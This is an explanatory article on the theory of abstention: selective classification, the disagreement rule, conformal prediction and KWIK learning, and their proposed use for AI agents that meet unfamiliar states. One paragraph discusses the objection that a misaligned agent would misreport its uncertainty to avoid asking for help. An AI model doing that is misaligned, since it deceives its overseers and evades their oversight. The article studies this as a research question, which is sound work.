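# Abstention guarantees for agents that meet states outside their training data

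## What an abstention guarantee promises and why agents might need one

An abstention guarantee is a theorem about a learning system that may answer "I don't know" instead of predicting or acting. It bounds how often the system is wrong when it does answer, and how often it declines. Computer scientists have proved such theorems for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, since the 1980s. Some AI safety researchers now want to apply the same principle to autonomous agents, so that an agent in a situation its training did not cover stops, asks a person, or does something harmless until help comes.

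*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda by the computer scientist Benjamin Plaut, gives an example of the problem. A robot learns to make coffee on work surfaces that hold only mugs and ingredients. In deployment, it encounters a surface with a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be bad, good, or unimportant, and the robot's training data is compatible with all three. More practice on surfaces without vases would not show which is correct. The designers could add vases to the training set, but the next unfamiliar object would raise the same problem.

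### States, policies and hypotheses

A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, which here means the positions of the arm, the mug and whatever else is on the table. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *training support* is the set of states to which the training distribution gives positive probability, and the table with the vase lies outside it. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that if the states an expert visits in the new environment do not overlap with those in the demonstrations, even unlimited demonstrations do not determine the right actions. They give the example of a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. An ordinary policy may attempt its usual turn and crash, whereas one with the option to stop can pull over.

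To generalise, a learner must assume something about which rules are possible. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules it considers; for an agent, this is a set of policies, called the policy class. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class. Labelled examples rule out hypotheses, and those that agree with all the data so far form the *version space*.

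Suppose the coffee robot must learn when to stop pouring, and the right rule has the form "stop once the cup is at least *a* percent full" for some unknown *a*. Such rules are called thresholds on a line. In the demonstrations, a person kept pouring at every level up to 60 percent and stopped at every level from 80 percent upwards. The version space therefore contains the thresholds above 60 and no higher than 80. These all give "keep pouring" at 50 percent and "stop" at 90 percent, but they give different answers at 70 percent. The *disagreement rule* commits only where every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, so the robot acts at 50 and 90 percent and abstains at 70. In formulas, ⊥ denotes abstention.

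Under realizability and with correct labels, this rule never errs. The true hypothesis agrees with every label, so it always stays in the version space, and any unanimous answer must match it. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) used this argument for a program that keeps a list of all candidate formulas and answers only when they agree.

The proof assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. It holds for states far outside the training support as well as for those inside it, but it depends entirely on the hypothesis class. If every policy in the robot's class ignores all objects except mugs and ingredients, they may all sweep the arm through the vase. The version space is then unanimous, and the robot commits to the action. Realizability has failed, but the unanimous vote doesn't reveal this. A class that contains every conceivable policy has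 a different problem. For each state the robot has not seen, it includes policies that recommend every possible action, so the disagreement rule abstains everywhere except on exact repeats of the training data. Abstention is useful only when the class is broad enough to contain the correct policy but narrow enough for the training data to determine the action in some unseen states.

The usual measure of a class's richness is its *VC dimension*, the size *d* of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have *d* = 1 because any single fill level can be labelled "pour" or "stop", depending on *a*, but no threshold stops at a lower level and pours at a higher one. When inputs arrive at random, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, and the *sample complexity*, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy and confidence, grows with *d*. But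 when an adversary picks the inputs one by one, no finite bound on mistakes is possible even for thresholds on the real line, as *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) recalls. The adversary can always present another level in the remaining gap between the known "pour" and "stop" levels and declare the learner's guess wrong, and the gap never closes. A learner that abstains in the gap avoids these mistakes, but the adversary can make it abstain without limit.

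Most of the theory concerns a milder change, *covariate shift*, in which different inputs occur but the correct answer to each input stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 and then had to read scans of COVID patients. The vase is also a case of covariate shift if its owner's wishes were the same all along and the training data didn't cover them. The paper's model excludes cases where the correct answers themselves change. For example, if a law on illegal images changes after training, an image that used to be acceptable may no longer be acceptable. An agent in that position would be in a familiar state, but the rule it had learned would now be wrong, and the disagreement rule would give it no reason to refuse.

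### Errors and refusals

Every abstention guarantee trades off errors when the system answers or acts against refusals on inputs it should handle. Either is trivial to control alone. Rivest and Sloan called a learner "reliable" if its definite answers are always correct, but noted that a program can achieve this by looking at no examples and answering "I don't know" to everything. They therefore also required the learner to be "useful", meaning that with high probability it says "I don't know" very rarely. A system that never refuses avoids all unnecessary refusals, but has no limit on its errors in unfamiliar states.

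The details of the counting matter more than one might expect. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the definitions that are now common:

- *Coverage* is the probability that the system commits on an input.
- *Selective risk* is the error rate among the inputs on which it commits, that is, the probability of committing and being wrong, divided by the coverage.

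Goldwasser and colleagues bound only the probability that the system commits and is wrong, without dividing by the probability that it commits. Suppose a system commits on 2 percent of inputs and errs on half of those. Its selective risk is 50 percent, but its error by their measure is 1 percent. The 1 percent figure is the right one for estimating total harm over many inputs, but it is a poor guide to whether to trust a particular action the system has decided to take.

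A *false abstention* is a refusal on an ordinary input of the kind seen in training. When deployment can differ from training, the theorems typically limit only these refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that no absolute bound on refusals in the new environment is possible, because in some environments the system should reject a great many inputs.

Goel and colleagues apply the pair to agents. Their policy must rarely stop in the training environment (completeness), and in the test environment it must have low *regret* before it stops (soundness). Regret is the gap between the agent's cost and that of a comparison policy, here the expert's. By this standard, a coffee robot that stops at a clear table commits a false abstention, but one that stops at the vase isn't penalized, and neither is one that stops at every table in its new kitchen. An agent can therefore meet both requirements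 and do no work in the place where its owner wanted to use it.

### How the idea reached AI safety

The proposal to use such guarantees for advanced AI came out of work on learning human values. In the 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, imagined a training set that labels many observations of happy people as good and many of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits this data may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and an agent with that rule might build animatronic figures. So they asked for systems that find the dimensions on which the training data gives no information and ask their operators about them.

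Two years later, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues took up the problem under the name "inductive ambiguity identification", which they credit to Soares and Fallenstein. They illustrate it with an old parable about an army neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about that case.

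Taylor and her co-authors wanted more than a low average error. They wanted guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because one small mistake can be catastrophic in safety-critical systems. Standard methods, such as conformal prediction, didn't provide this. Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible answers that contains the true one, say, about 95 percent of the time, which they judged insufficient where even a single error could be highly undesirable. It also needs the data to stay roughly similar over time, but an agent's own behaviour can change the data it meets. For example, once the Soviets learn that the classifier is in use, they may start to disguise their tanks.

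Taylor and colleagues cited *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) as a precedent for the stronger demand. Its learner receives inputs in any order, possibly chosen by an adversary. For each input, it must either give an accurate answer or output ⊥ ("I don't know") and then observe the answer, possibly with noise. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, and the total number of ⊥ outputs must stay below a fixed bound. In the tank case, a learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would output ⊥ on a bright picture of an American tank, because the two disagree. This works only if someone has included both hypotheses in the learner's class. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledged that efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes and that the guarantees needed realizability.

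Plaut restates the idea for present-day agents as accepting that deployment will differ from training, trying to detect when it does, and then acting cautiously. He starts from the hope that a system behaved well in training, since developers would otherwise have had little reason to deploy it. Bad behaviour in deployment therefore probably comes from some difference between the two. One of his examples is a self-driving car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Investigators attributed the collision partly to the car's inability to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

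He considers three alternatives and thinks each is worth pursuing but none is enough:

1. *Train on everything.* Designers cannot list every situation in an open environment, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet situations that were not even possible when it was trained.
2. *Train the system to generalise correctly every time.* The vase is the counterexample. Where several answers fit the data equally well, no learning method can extract the right one from that data alone.
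3. *Supervise constantly.* People cannot watch every agent as the number of agents grows, and they may react too slowly to check each action before it happens. A second AI system could do the watching, but it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations.

The second point is logically sound, but how often it applies depends on what counts as training data. A language model's initial training text includes a great deal about vases and their owners, before anyone trains it to make coffee. Plaut notes that a situation can be new relative to a model's later, specialised training but familiar from that initial text. For such systems, truly undetermined cases may be rarer than the robot example suggests. They are also harder to identify, because developers often do not publish their training data.

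He recommends that agents request supervision when they need it, so that one person might oversee many agents. When an agent recognises that it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, it calls on a *mentor*, a supervisor who can supply the right action or take over. Until the mentor responds, or if there is none, the agent uses a *fallback*, such as doing nothing or following a simple policy believed safe. Plaut and his collaborators have proved guarantees both for agents with a mentor and for agents with only a fallback, and have run experiments with game-playing and language model agents.

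The most serious objection Plaut discusses is that a misaligned agent, one with aims its designers did not intend, would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He grants this, but replies that the method is meant for use in training, not for catching a deceptive agent afterwards. An agent designed to be unsure of its true objective, he argues, has a reason to ask. That is a fair reply, but the theorems cover only a learner that applies its abstention rule faithfully, and whether training produces such a learner is a separate question. Plaut also excludes some failures, including faults already present in training and harm that arises from interactions between agents that are each safe alone.

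*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists abstention among its open problems. The goal is to find principled methods that let agents decline unsafe or low-confidence items while the overseer still learns as much as possible and overall regret stays bounded.

### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on abstention guarantees can be made with four premises. If all four hold, a developer has good reason to deploy an agent in a setting that its training data doesn't fully cover, provided the agent refuses to act in states missing from the data.

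1. The agent is right when it acts.
2. It acts often enough to be useful.
3. The guarantee covers the states that the agent will actually meet.
4. Abstaining is itself safe.

The first two are in tension, as the trivial cases show, and any serious theorem has to guarantee both. Agents differ most in the third from the classifiers for which researchers developed the theory. A classifier's answer doesn't normally change its next input, but an agent's action helps determine its next state, so one wrong action can take the agent outside the region the theorem covers.

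The fourth premise is easy to overlook because it is often built into the mathematics. In the model of Goel and colleagues, the agent is penalized only for the steps before it stops, so nothing that happens afterwards counts against it. This may be close to the truth for a car that has pulled off the road, but the coffee robot that abstains at 70 percent by freezing with the pot still tilted will spill coffee over the table.

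Theorems on reject options and knows-what-it-knows learning mainly concern the first two premises. Those on arbitrary shift, inserted inputs and stopping rules mainly concern the third, and those on help-seeking and fallbacks mainly concern the fourth. Experiments with trained networks test whether real systems come close to meeting the conditions the proofs require.

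## Rejecting inputs when deployment resembles training

The earliest results on abstention assume that each deployment input is drawn independently from the distribution that produced the training examples. A system still has two reasons to abstain. The input may be ambiguous, so that even someone who knew the distribution perfectly could not be sure of the answer. Or the input may have a definite answer that the training sample was too small to reveal.

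### Chow's rule

Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares the choice between predicting and abstaining to that of a general practitioner faced with ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can make a diagnosis that may be wrong, or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0 and a referral has a loss of *c*. If the most likely diagnosis has probability *p*, making it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The doctor should therefore make that diagnosis when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *c*, and refer the patient otherwise.

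This is Chow's rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow, who analysed it for pattern recognition systems. With *c* = 0.1, one error is as bad as ten refusals, and the doctor makes a diagnosis only when at least 90 percent certain. At 95 percent certainty, the expected loss from a diagnosis is 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a referral. At 80 percent it is 0.2, so the doctor refers the patient to the specialist. If there are only two possible answers, the better one always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining is never the better choice when *c* is above 0.5.

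Every answer given under the rule has at most a *c* chance of being wrong, so the selective risk can't exceed *c*. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the refusal rate changes with *c*. Suppose that raising *c* from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the system answer an extra 2 percent of inputs. Those inputs have a 10 to 11 percent chance of error, so they add about 0.2 percentage points to the share of all inputs that the system gets wrong. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without labelled test cases.

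All of this requires the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite later work arguing that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when a system has to estimate them and makes mistakes. The coffee robot doesn't even have frequencies in its training data from which to estimate *p*, because whether the owner minds a broken vase is a fixed fact. A neural network will still output some number for the table with the vase, and if that number is 0.97, the robot goes ahead under the rule.

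The cost *c* can also be hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting it for an autopilot that hands control back to a driver. A common alternative is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the "bounded-improvement model".

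### Setting a threshold and certifying it

Most practical systems use a confidence score in place of the true probability and commit when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold accepts more inputs and usually leads to more errors. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. The curve depends only on how the score ranks the inputs, so a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still be good for deciding which inputs to refuse.

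Geifman and El-Yaniv drew these curves for image classifiers, using two scores. The first was the network's largest output, after scaling the outputs to add up to one. The second was how much the network's answer varied when they ran it several times with random parts switched off. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same network at 60 percent coverage had about 10 percent error with the first score and more than 20 percent with the second.

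A curve measured on a finite sample can look better than the truth, especially if someone has picked the threshold by looking at that sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure corrects for this. It needs a trained classifier, a target error rate and a set of *m* labelled examples that played no part in training:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and take the middle score as a first candidate threshold.
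2. Count the errors among the examples that the threshold accepts. Compute the error rate at which so few errors would have been very unlikely, using the exact binomial formula. This is the upper bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. If not, try a higher one.
4. Stop after about log₂ *m* rounds, and report the final threshold with its bound.

Each round gets an equal share of δ, the permitted chance of failure, so the bounds for all candidates hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem makes no assumptions about the network or the score, so the bound is valid even when the score is poor, though it may then be well above the target.

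Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that was 93.5 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With a target of 1 percent error and δ = 0.001, the resulting classifier answered 78.6 percent of a fresh test set and got 0.92 percent of those answers wrong. With a target of 5 percent, it answered 96 percent. On ImageNet, they certified 2 percent error for a classifier that answered almost 60 percent of the images, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

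Certifying a much lower error rate takes far more data. If a system's true error rate on accepted cases is *b*, the probability that it gets all *n* accepted test cases right is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound, *b* ≈ 3/*n*. Certifying an error rate of at most 1 percent therefore takes about 300 accepted cases with no errors, and certifying at most one error in a million takes about three million. At 60 percent coverage, a developer would have to label five million cases to get three million accepted ones. If the system got one of those wrong, the developer would need about 4.7 million accepted cases.

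Better statistics would not help much, since the binomial bound is already the tightest possible for this kind of test. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the procedure had about 5,000 labelled pictures and had to cover 13 rounds. Even with no mistakes, the bound could not have fallen below about 0.19 percent. Such a test therefore can't establish the zero-mistake guarantee that Taylor and her co-authors wanted.

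### Perfect selective classification

The disagreement rule's guarantee of zero errors rests on an assumption rather than on testing. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this result "perfect learning". It leaves open how many inputs the rule rejects.

A method that is certain never to err must refuse every input that the disagreement rule refuses, which is every input on which two hypotheses in the version space disagree. If the method answered such an input, at least one of those hypotheses would contradict its answer. The data does not exclude that hypothesis, so it could be the true one, and the method would then be wrong on an input that might well occur.

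For a finite class of |F| hypotheses and *m* examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the rule answers at least 93 percent of inputs and is never wrong. A learner that always answers has an error rate of at most (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*, or 0.1 percent here. Avoiding errors on at most 0.1 percent of inputs may therefore mean refusing up to 7 percent of them. The gap between the two bounds widens for larger classes, because the refusal bound grows with the size of the class and the error bound grows only with its logarithm.

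El-Yaniv and Wiener show that their coverage bound is the best possible, up to constant factors, using a hypothesis class of the following form. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of a thousand household objects is fragile. Each sturdy object it handles rules out only one hypothesis, so until it finds the fragile one, it has to refuse every object it hasn't yet tried.

#### When an infinite class is easy

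Infinite classes can be much easier than this. One example is the coffee robot's threshold for when to stop pouring. If a person demonstrates the right action at 100 fill levels chosen uniformly at random, the nearest "pour" example lies on average about one percentage point below the true threshold, and the nearest "stop" example about one point above it. The robot abstains in this gap of about 2 points and makes no errors outside it. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the gap is narrower than 5 points. A robot that had to answer every time would place its cut-off in the middle of the gap and err on about 0.5 percent of inputs, so abstaining avoids those errors by refusing about 2 percent of inputs.

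The learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient*, which generalises this exchange rate. For a given *r*, the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses disagree, counting only hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a share *r* of the inputs. The coefficient θ is the region's share of the inputs divided by *r*, at its largest over the relevant range of *r*. For thresholds, the hypotheses within *r* of the truth have cut-offs up to *r* on either side of the true one, so they disagree over a stretch of width 2*r*, and θ = 2, as *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows. If every hypothesis in the version space has an error rate of at most *r*, the disagreement rule refuses at most θ*r* of the inputs.

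The coefficient θ can be large even for simple classifiers. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) gives the known value for classifiers that divide a sphere in *k* dimensions with a flat cut through its centre. When the inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere, θ is about π√*k*, to within a factor of four. In 10,000 dimensions, π√*k* is roughly 300. Even if every classifier in the version space had an error rate below 0.1 percent, there could still be disagreement among them on something like 30 percent of inputs.

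#### When coverage falls to zero

For some simple classes, the learner may have to refuse every input it hasn't seen. Suppose the robot's rule is instead "stop only at fill levels between *a* and *b*", and the person never stopped in any demonstration. For each level the robot hasn't seen, some interval contains that level and none of the demonstrated ones. The hypotheses therefore disagree at every new level, however many demonstrations the robot has had.

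El-Yaniv and Wiener give a geometric case in which both answers occur equally often. The inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with positive examples on one and negative examples on the other, and the hypotheses are straight lines. For any two neighbouring examples on the same arc, a line can separate the stretch between them from the rest of the arc and still classify every example correctly. The learner therefore refuses every new point, and its coverage is zero for any finite sample. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of only 3, so a learner that always answered would soon be very accurate here, but a finite VC dimension does not guarantee a low refusal rate.

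The *star number* governs refusals in the worst case. It is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains a hypothesis and, for each point, another hypothesis that disagrees with the first at that point but agrees with it on the rest of the set. Thresholds have a star number of 2. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that the star number is infinite for intervals, rectangles, and linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), the star number also equals the largest value that the disagreement coefficient can take over all distributions and true rules.

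*Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives a bound with an explicit constant. With *n* examples, the loss of the disagreement rule is at most (6.33/*n*)(*s*ₙ + ln(2/δ)), where *s*ₙ comes from the star number. All of this loss comes from refusals, because the rule makes no errors. For thresholds with 100 examples and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 36 percent, but the true figure is almost always below 5 percent. Worst-case formulas can be far too pessimistic when the distribution is easy.

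A developer can get a tighter bound by using the data. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, measure the size *t* of the smallest subset of the training examples that yields the same version space as the full set. For thresholds, two examples are enough, the highest "pour" and the lowest "stop". The probability of landing in the disputed region is at most a constant times (*t* + log(1/δ))/*n*. The size *t* never exceeds the star number and is often much smaller.

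El-Yaniv and Wiener use an earlier version of this idea to get a positive result for linear classifiers. If the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds (a mixture of Gaussians) in *d* dimensions, their bound on the refusal rate shrinks roughly like (log *m*)^(d²)/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. They call this a strong indication of practical promise. The bound does show that coverage approaches 100 percent as *m* grows, but in ten dimensions, ignoring constants, it falls below 1 only when *m* passes about 10²⁸¹. Actual coverage may be good at much smaller *m*, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

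The rule is practical for linear classifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the training set, once with each label, and check each time whether a line still separates the data. If it does both times, the system abstains. The same test on a large neural network would require retraining it twice for each input. Such a network can usually fit either label, so it would abstain on almost every input.

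A learner can't guarantee zero errors when labels are noisy or the true rule is missing from its hypothesis class. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under a condition that limits how noisy the problem is, a learner that abstains in a disputed region can still match the best hypothesis in the class wherever it answers. The learner abstains less often as data accumulates, at a rate that again depends on the disagreement coefficient. However, the guarantee is weak if the best hypothesis in the class is poor.

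### When the inputs change

A certified threshold and the disagreement rule behave differently when deployment stops resembling training. Suppose a threshold has a certified selective risk of 1 percent, and all the errors come from one rare kind of input that makes up 1 percent of accepted cases and that the system always gets wrong. If half of the accepted cases in a new environment are of this kind, the error rate among accepted cases rises to 50 percent, even though the network, the threshold and the correct answer to every input are unchanged. The refusal rate may not change either, so a developer who monitors only that rate would see nothing unusual.

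The certificate was correct for the average over the old inputs, but that average has changed. If no accepted input becomes more than *k* times as common among the accepted cases, the error rate grows at most *k*-fold. In the example, the bad inputs became 50 times as common. For a state outside the training support, there is no such *k*. Kalai and Kanade (2021) recall in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that a learner that must always answer cannot have an accuracy guarantee for arbitrary new inputs.

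Under covariate shift, and even when an adversary selects the inputs, the disagreement rule stays correct as long as realizability holds, but it can lose coverage. If the undecided gap runs from 69 to 71 percent and the new kitchen's cups always reach the robot about 70 percent full, the robot refuses every time and never makes coffee. Kalai and Kanade point out that the rule can abstain on everything even without a shift, and they avoid some of these refusals by also using unlabelled inputs from deployment.

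A developer therefore has to choose which assumption to rely on. The certified threshold works with any classifier, but only if future inputs resemble past ones, and by definition they won't for an agent that will meet states outside its training data. Realizability may hold for such an agent, but a developer can't confirm it using only test cases from the training distribution.

### Conformal prediction and the limits of averages

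A guarantee that held for each input separately, without any hypothesis class, would be better than either, because it would still hold if the frequencies of the inputs changed in any way. Conformal prediction looks like a candidate, since it adds a guarantee to almost any model and assumes very little.

In its simplest form, conformal prediction uses a score for how badly an answer fits an input, such as one minus the network's probability for that answer. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that the model has not trained on. She scores the true answer in each and finds the 95th smallest score. For a new input, the method outputs every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the 99 examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then the new true answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is among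 the lowest 95 with probability 95 percent, and the output set then contains the true answer. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) states the general result that, under exchangeability, the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure rate.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A shift between training and deployment breaks exchangeability, and Taylor and her co-authors objected that an agent's own actions can break it too.

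A system can use this method to abstain by answering only when the set contains exactly one answer. However, the 95 percent guarantee covers all inputs together and may not hold for the ones the system answers. Suppose the set contains a single answer on 10 percent of inputs and is wrong on half of these, while on all other inputs it contains several answers, including the right one. The set then contains the right answer on 95 percent of inputs, as required, but half of the answers the system gives are wrong, a selective risk of 50 percent.

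Even without abstention, the guarantee is an average over inputs. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that the success rate can be higher than promised on easy inputs and much lower on hard ones. A patient or an agent's owner cares about their own case, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for each input are impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

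The reason is clearest when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever repeats. For any new input *x* and any answer *y*, however absurd, some other distribution agrees with the real one everywhere except in a tiny region around *x*, where the correct answer is *y*. A sample would almost certainly look the same under both distributions. A method that is valid at every input under every distribution must therefore allow for *y*.

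*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states as a theorem that any method with such a guarantee must, at every input, include each possible answer in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. For an agent with two possible actions and α = 0.05, the set would contain both actions, and the agent would abstain, at least 90 percent of the time. Barber and her co-authors look for useful compromises between this guarantee and one that holds only on average.

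The disagreement rule avoids the impossibility result because it does not cover every distribution. Its hypothesis class excludes absurd answers in advance. For the coffee robot, the threshold class rules out a case where the correct action is "pour" at 50 percent, "stop" at 50.01 percent and "pour" again at 50.02 percent. Any useful guarantee about a single new state must depend on an assumption of this kind.

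### Learning actions from recorded outcomes

So far, the training data has included the correct answer to each input. But an agent often learns from records that show what someone did and how it turned out, not how the alternative would have turned out. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this setting, with personalised medicine as a main example. Each record contains a patient's characteristics, which of two treatments the patient received, and an outcome between 0 and 1. The learner must produce a policy that assigns one of the treatments or abstains.

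The reward for abstaining is the average of the two treatments' expected outcomes plus a fixed bonus *p*. The bonus represents the value of deferring to an expert or a safe default rather than choosing a treatment by coin toss. When the treatments' expected outcomes differ by less than *p*, abstaining has a higher expected reward than either treatment.

The algorithm resembles the disagreement rule but does not assume that the best possible policy is in the class. It splits the records into two halves. It uses the first half to find the policy that looks best and a set of others that look nearly as good, weighting each record by how likely the patient was to receive the recorded treatment. It then modifies the near-best policies so that each abstains wherever it disagrees with the best-looking one. It uses the second half to pick the best of these modified policies.

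With *n* records and a policy class of VC dimension *d*, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

(*d* log(*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / (*p* *n* κ²).

Regret is measured against the best policy in the class that never abstains. Every patient had at least a probability κ of receiving each treatment. Without the bonus, the bound shrinks only as 1/√*n*, which is in general the best possible rate without further assumptions. A hundredfold increase in records cuts the regret bound about a hundredfold with the bonus, ignoring the logarithm, and about tenfold without it. The improvement weakens as *p* gets smaller, and a bonus of 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100.

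The faster rate depends on abstention being worth that much. This assumption is reasonable in a hospital with a specialist on call, but if the default is worse than a coin toss between the treatments, the policy's value in the theorem includes a benefit that no patient receives. Sawarni and colleagues also describe a version that relies less on the bonus. It replaces each abstention with the treatment that an existing baseline policy would give, and adopts the new policy only if separate test data shows an improvement with high confidence. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, its false approval rate stayed at or below the permitted 5 percent. A simpler method did better with 500 records or fewer, but the abstaining method found more and larger improvements with 1,000 or more.

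They also connect the bonus to distribution shift. Suppose treatment outcomes may have changed since the records were made, by at most α in a standard measure of distance between distributions. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case result is then equivalent to maximising the abstention reward with *p* = α/2. This protects against a limited change in how well the treatments work, for example because the data is old, but not against new kinds of patients. The regret is an average over patients like those in the records, so what the policy does for a patient unlike any of them doesn't affect it.

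## Learning without mistakes: the knows-what-it-knows framework

The knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) framework of Li and colleagues makes no assumption about how inputs arise, so it can cover an agent whose own actions affect which inputs it meets next. Its guarantee requires realizability and a label after each abstention.

### The protocol

A run goes as follows:

1. The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ.
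2. The environment picks the true rule from H, as an adversary would.
3. In each round, the environment picks an input, again as an adversary would, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either an answer or ⊥. Any answer must be within ε of the true value. A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
5. After ⊥, the learner observes the true value, possibly with noise. After an answer, it observes nothing.

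The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of ⊥ outputs in a run must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. Ideally, this bound grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a navigation problem. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and wants to take the lowest-cost route of three. Three numbers describe each stretch of road, and their weighted sum is its cost. The agent can see the numbers but doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It learns a stretch's cost only by travelling along it.

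On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route, which has four stretches described by [1,1,1] and one by [1,0,0]. The first four cost 3 each and the other costs 1, for a total of 13. An ordinary learner might now settle on the weights 1, 1 and 1, which fit these observations perfectly. With those weights, the other two routes would appear to cost 14 each, so the agent would take the middle route forever, even though the top route actually costs 12.

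A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determines. The bottom route has [0,1,1] and [0,0,0] in place of [1,0,0]. Since [0,1,1] = [1,1,1] − [1,0,0], the [0,1,1] stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the [0,0,0] stretch costs nothing. The bottom route therefore costs 14. The top route includes [0,0,1] stretches, which no combination of the observed stretches can produce. The learner outputs ⊥ for these, and the agent tries the top route to learn their cost. The learner can then solve for all three weights and never needs to abstain again. With *d* numbers per stretch, the agent takes a suboptimal route at most *d* times.

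For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues give the *enumeration algorithm*, which applies the disagreement rule as labels arrive. After each ⊥, the learner sees the true answer and deletes every hypothesis that was wrong. Because the learner abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, each abstention removes at least one. The true rule is never deleted, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

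In one example, the owner of a bar with 20 regulars wants to predict fights. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The regulars can form more than a million different groups, and a learner that only memorised outcomes might have to abstain once on each. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 379 times. It predicts correctly for all other groups, including ones the owner has never seen together.

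### The price in refusals

Li and colleagues knew of no general measure, comparable to the VC dimension, that would give the bound for any class. They instead worked out algorithms one class at a time. Some of their bounds are:

| What the learner has to learn | Bound on the number of abstentions |
|---|---|
| A rule from a finite class, without noise | Number of hypotheses minus 1 |
| Distance to an unknown point in the plane, without noise | 3 |
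| A linear function of *d* variables, without noise | *d* |
| The probability that a coin lands heads | (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) |
| A linear function of *d* variables, with noise | Õ(*d*³/ε⁴) |

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

Noise greatly increases the number of abstentions. The coin problem has only one input, and each ⊥ lets the learner see one toss. The learner needs about 1,060 tosses to estimate the probability of heads to within 0.05 with 99 percent confidence. If it could observe the probability directly, it would abstain once. For linear functions of ten variables with ε = 0.1, *d*³/ε⁴ is ten million, compared with ten abstentions in the noiseless case. The noisy figure is only an upper bound, and actual learners may need far fewer abstentions, but halving ε multiplies the bound by 16.

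### Why certainty can cost exponentially more than guessing

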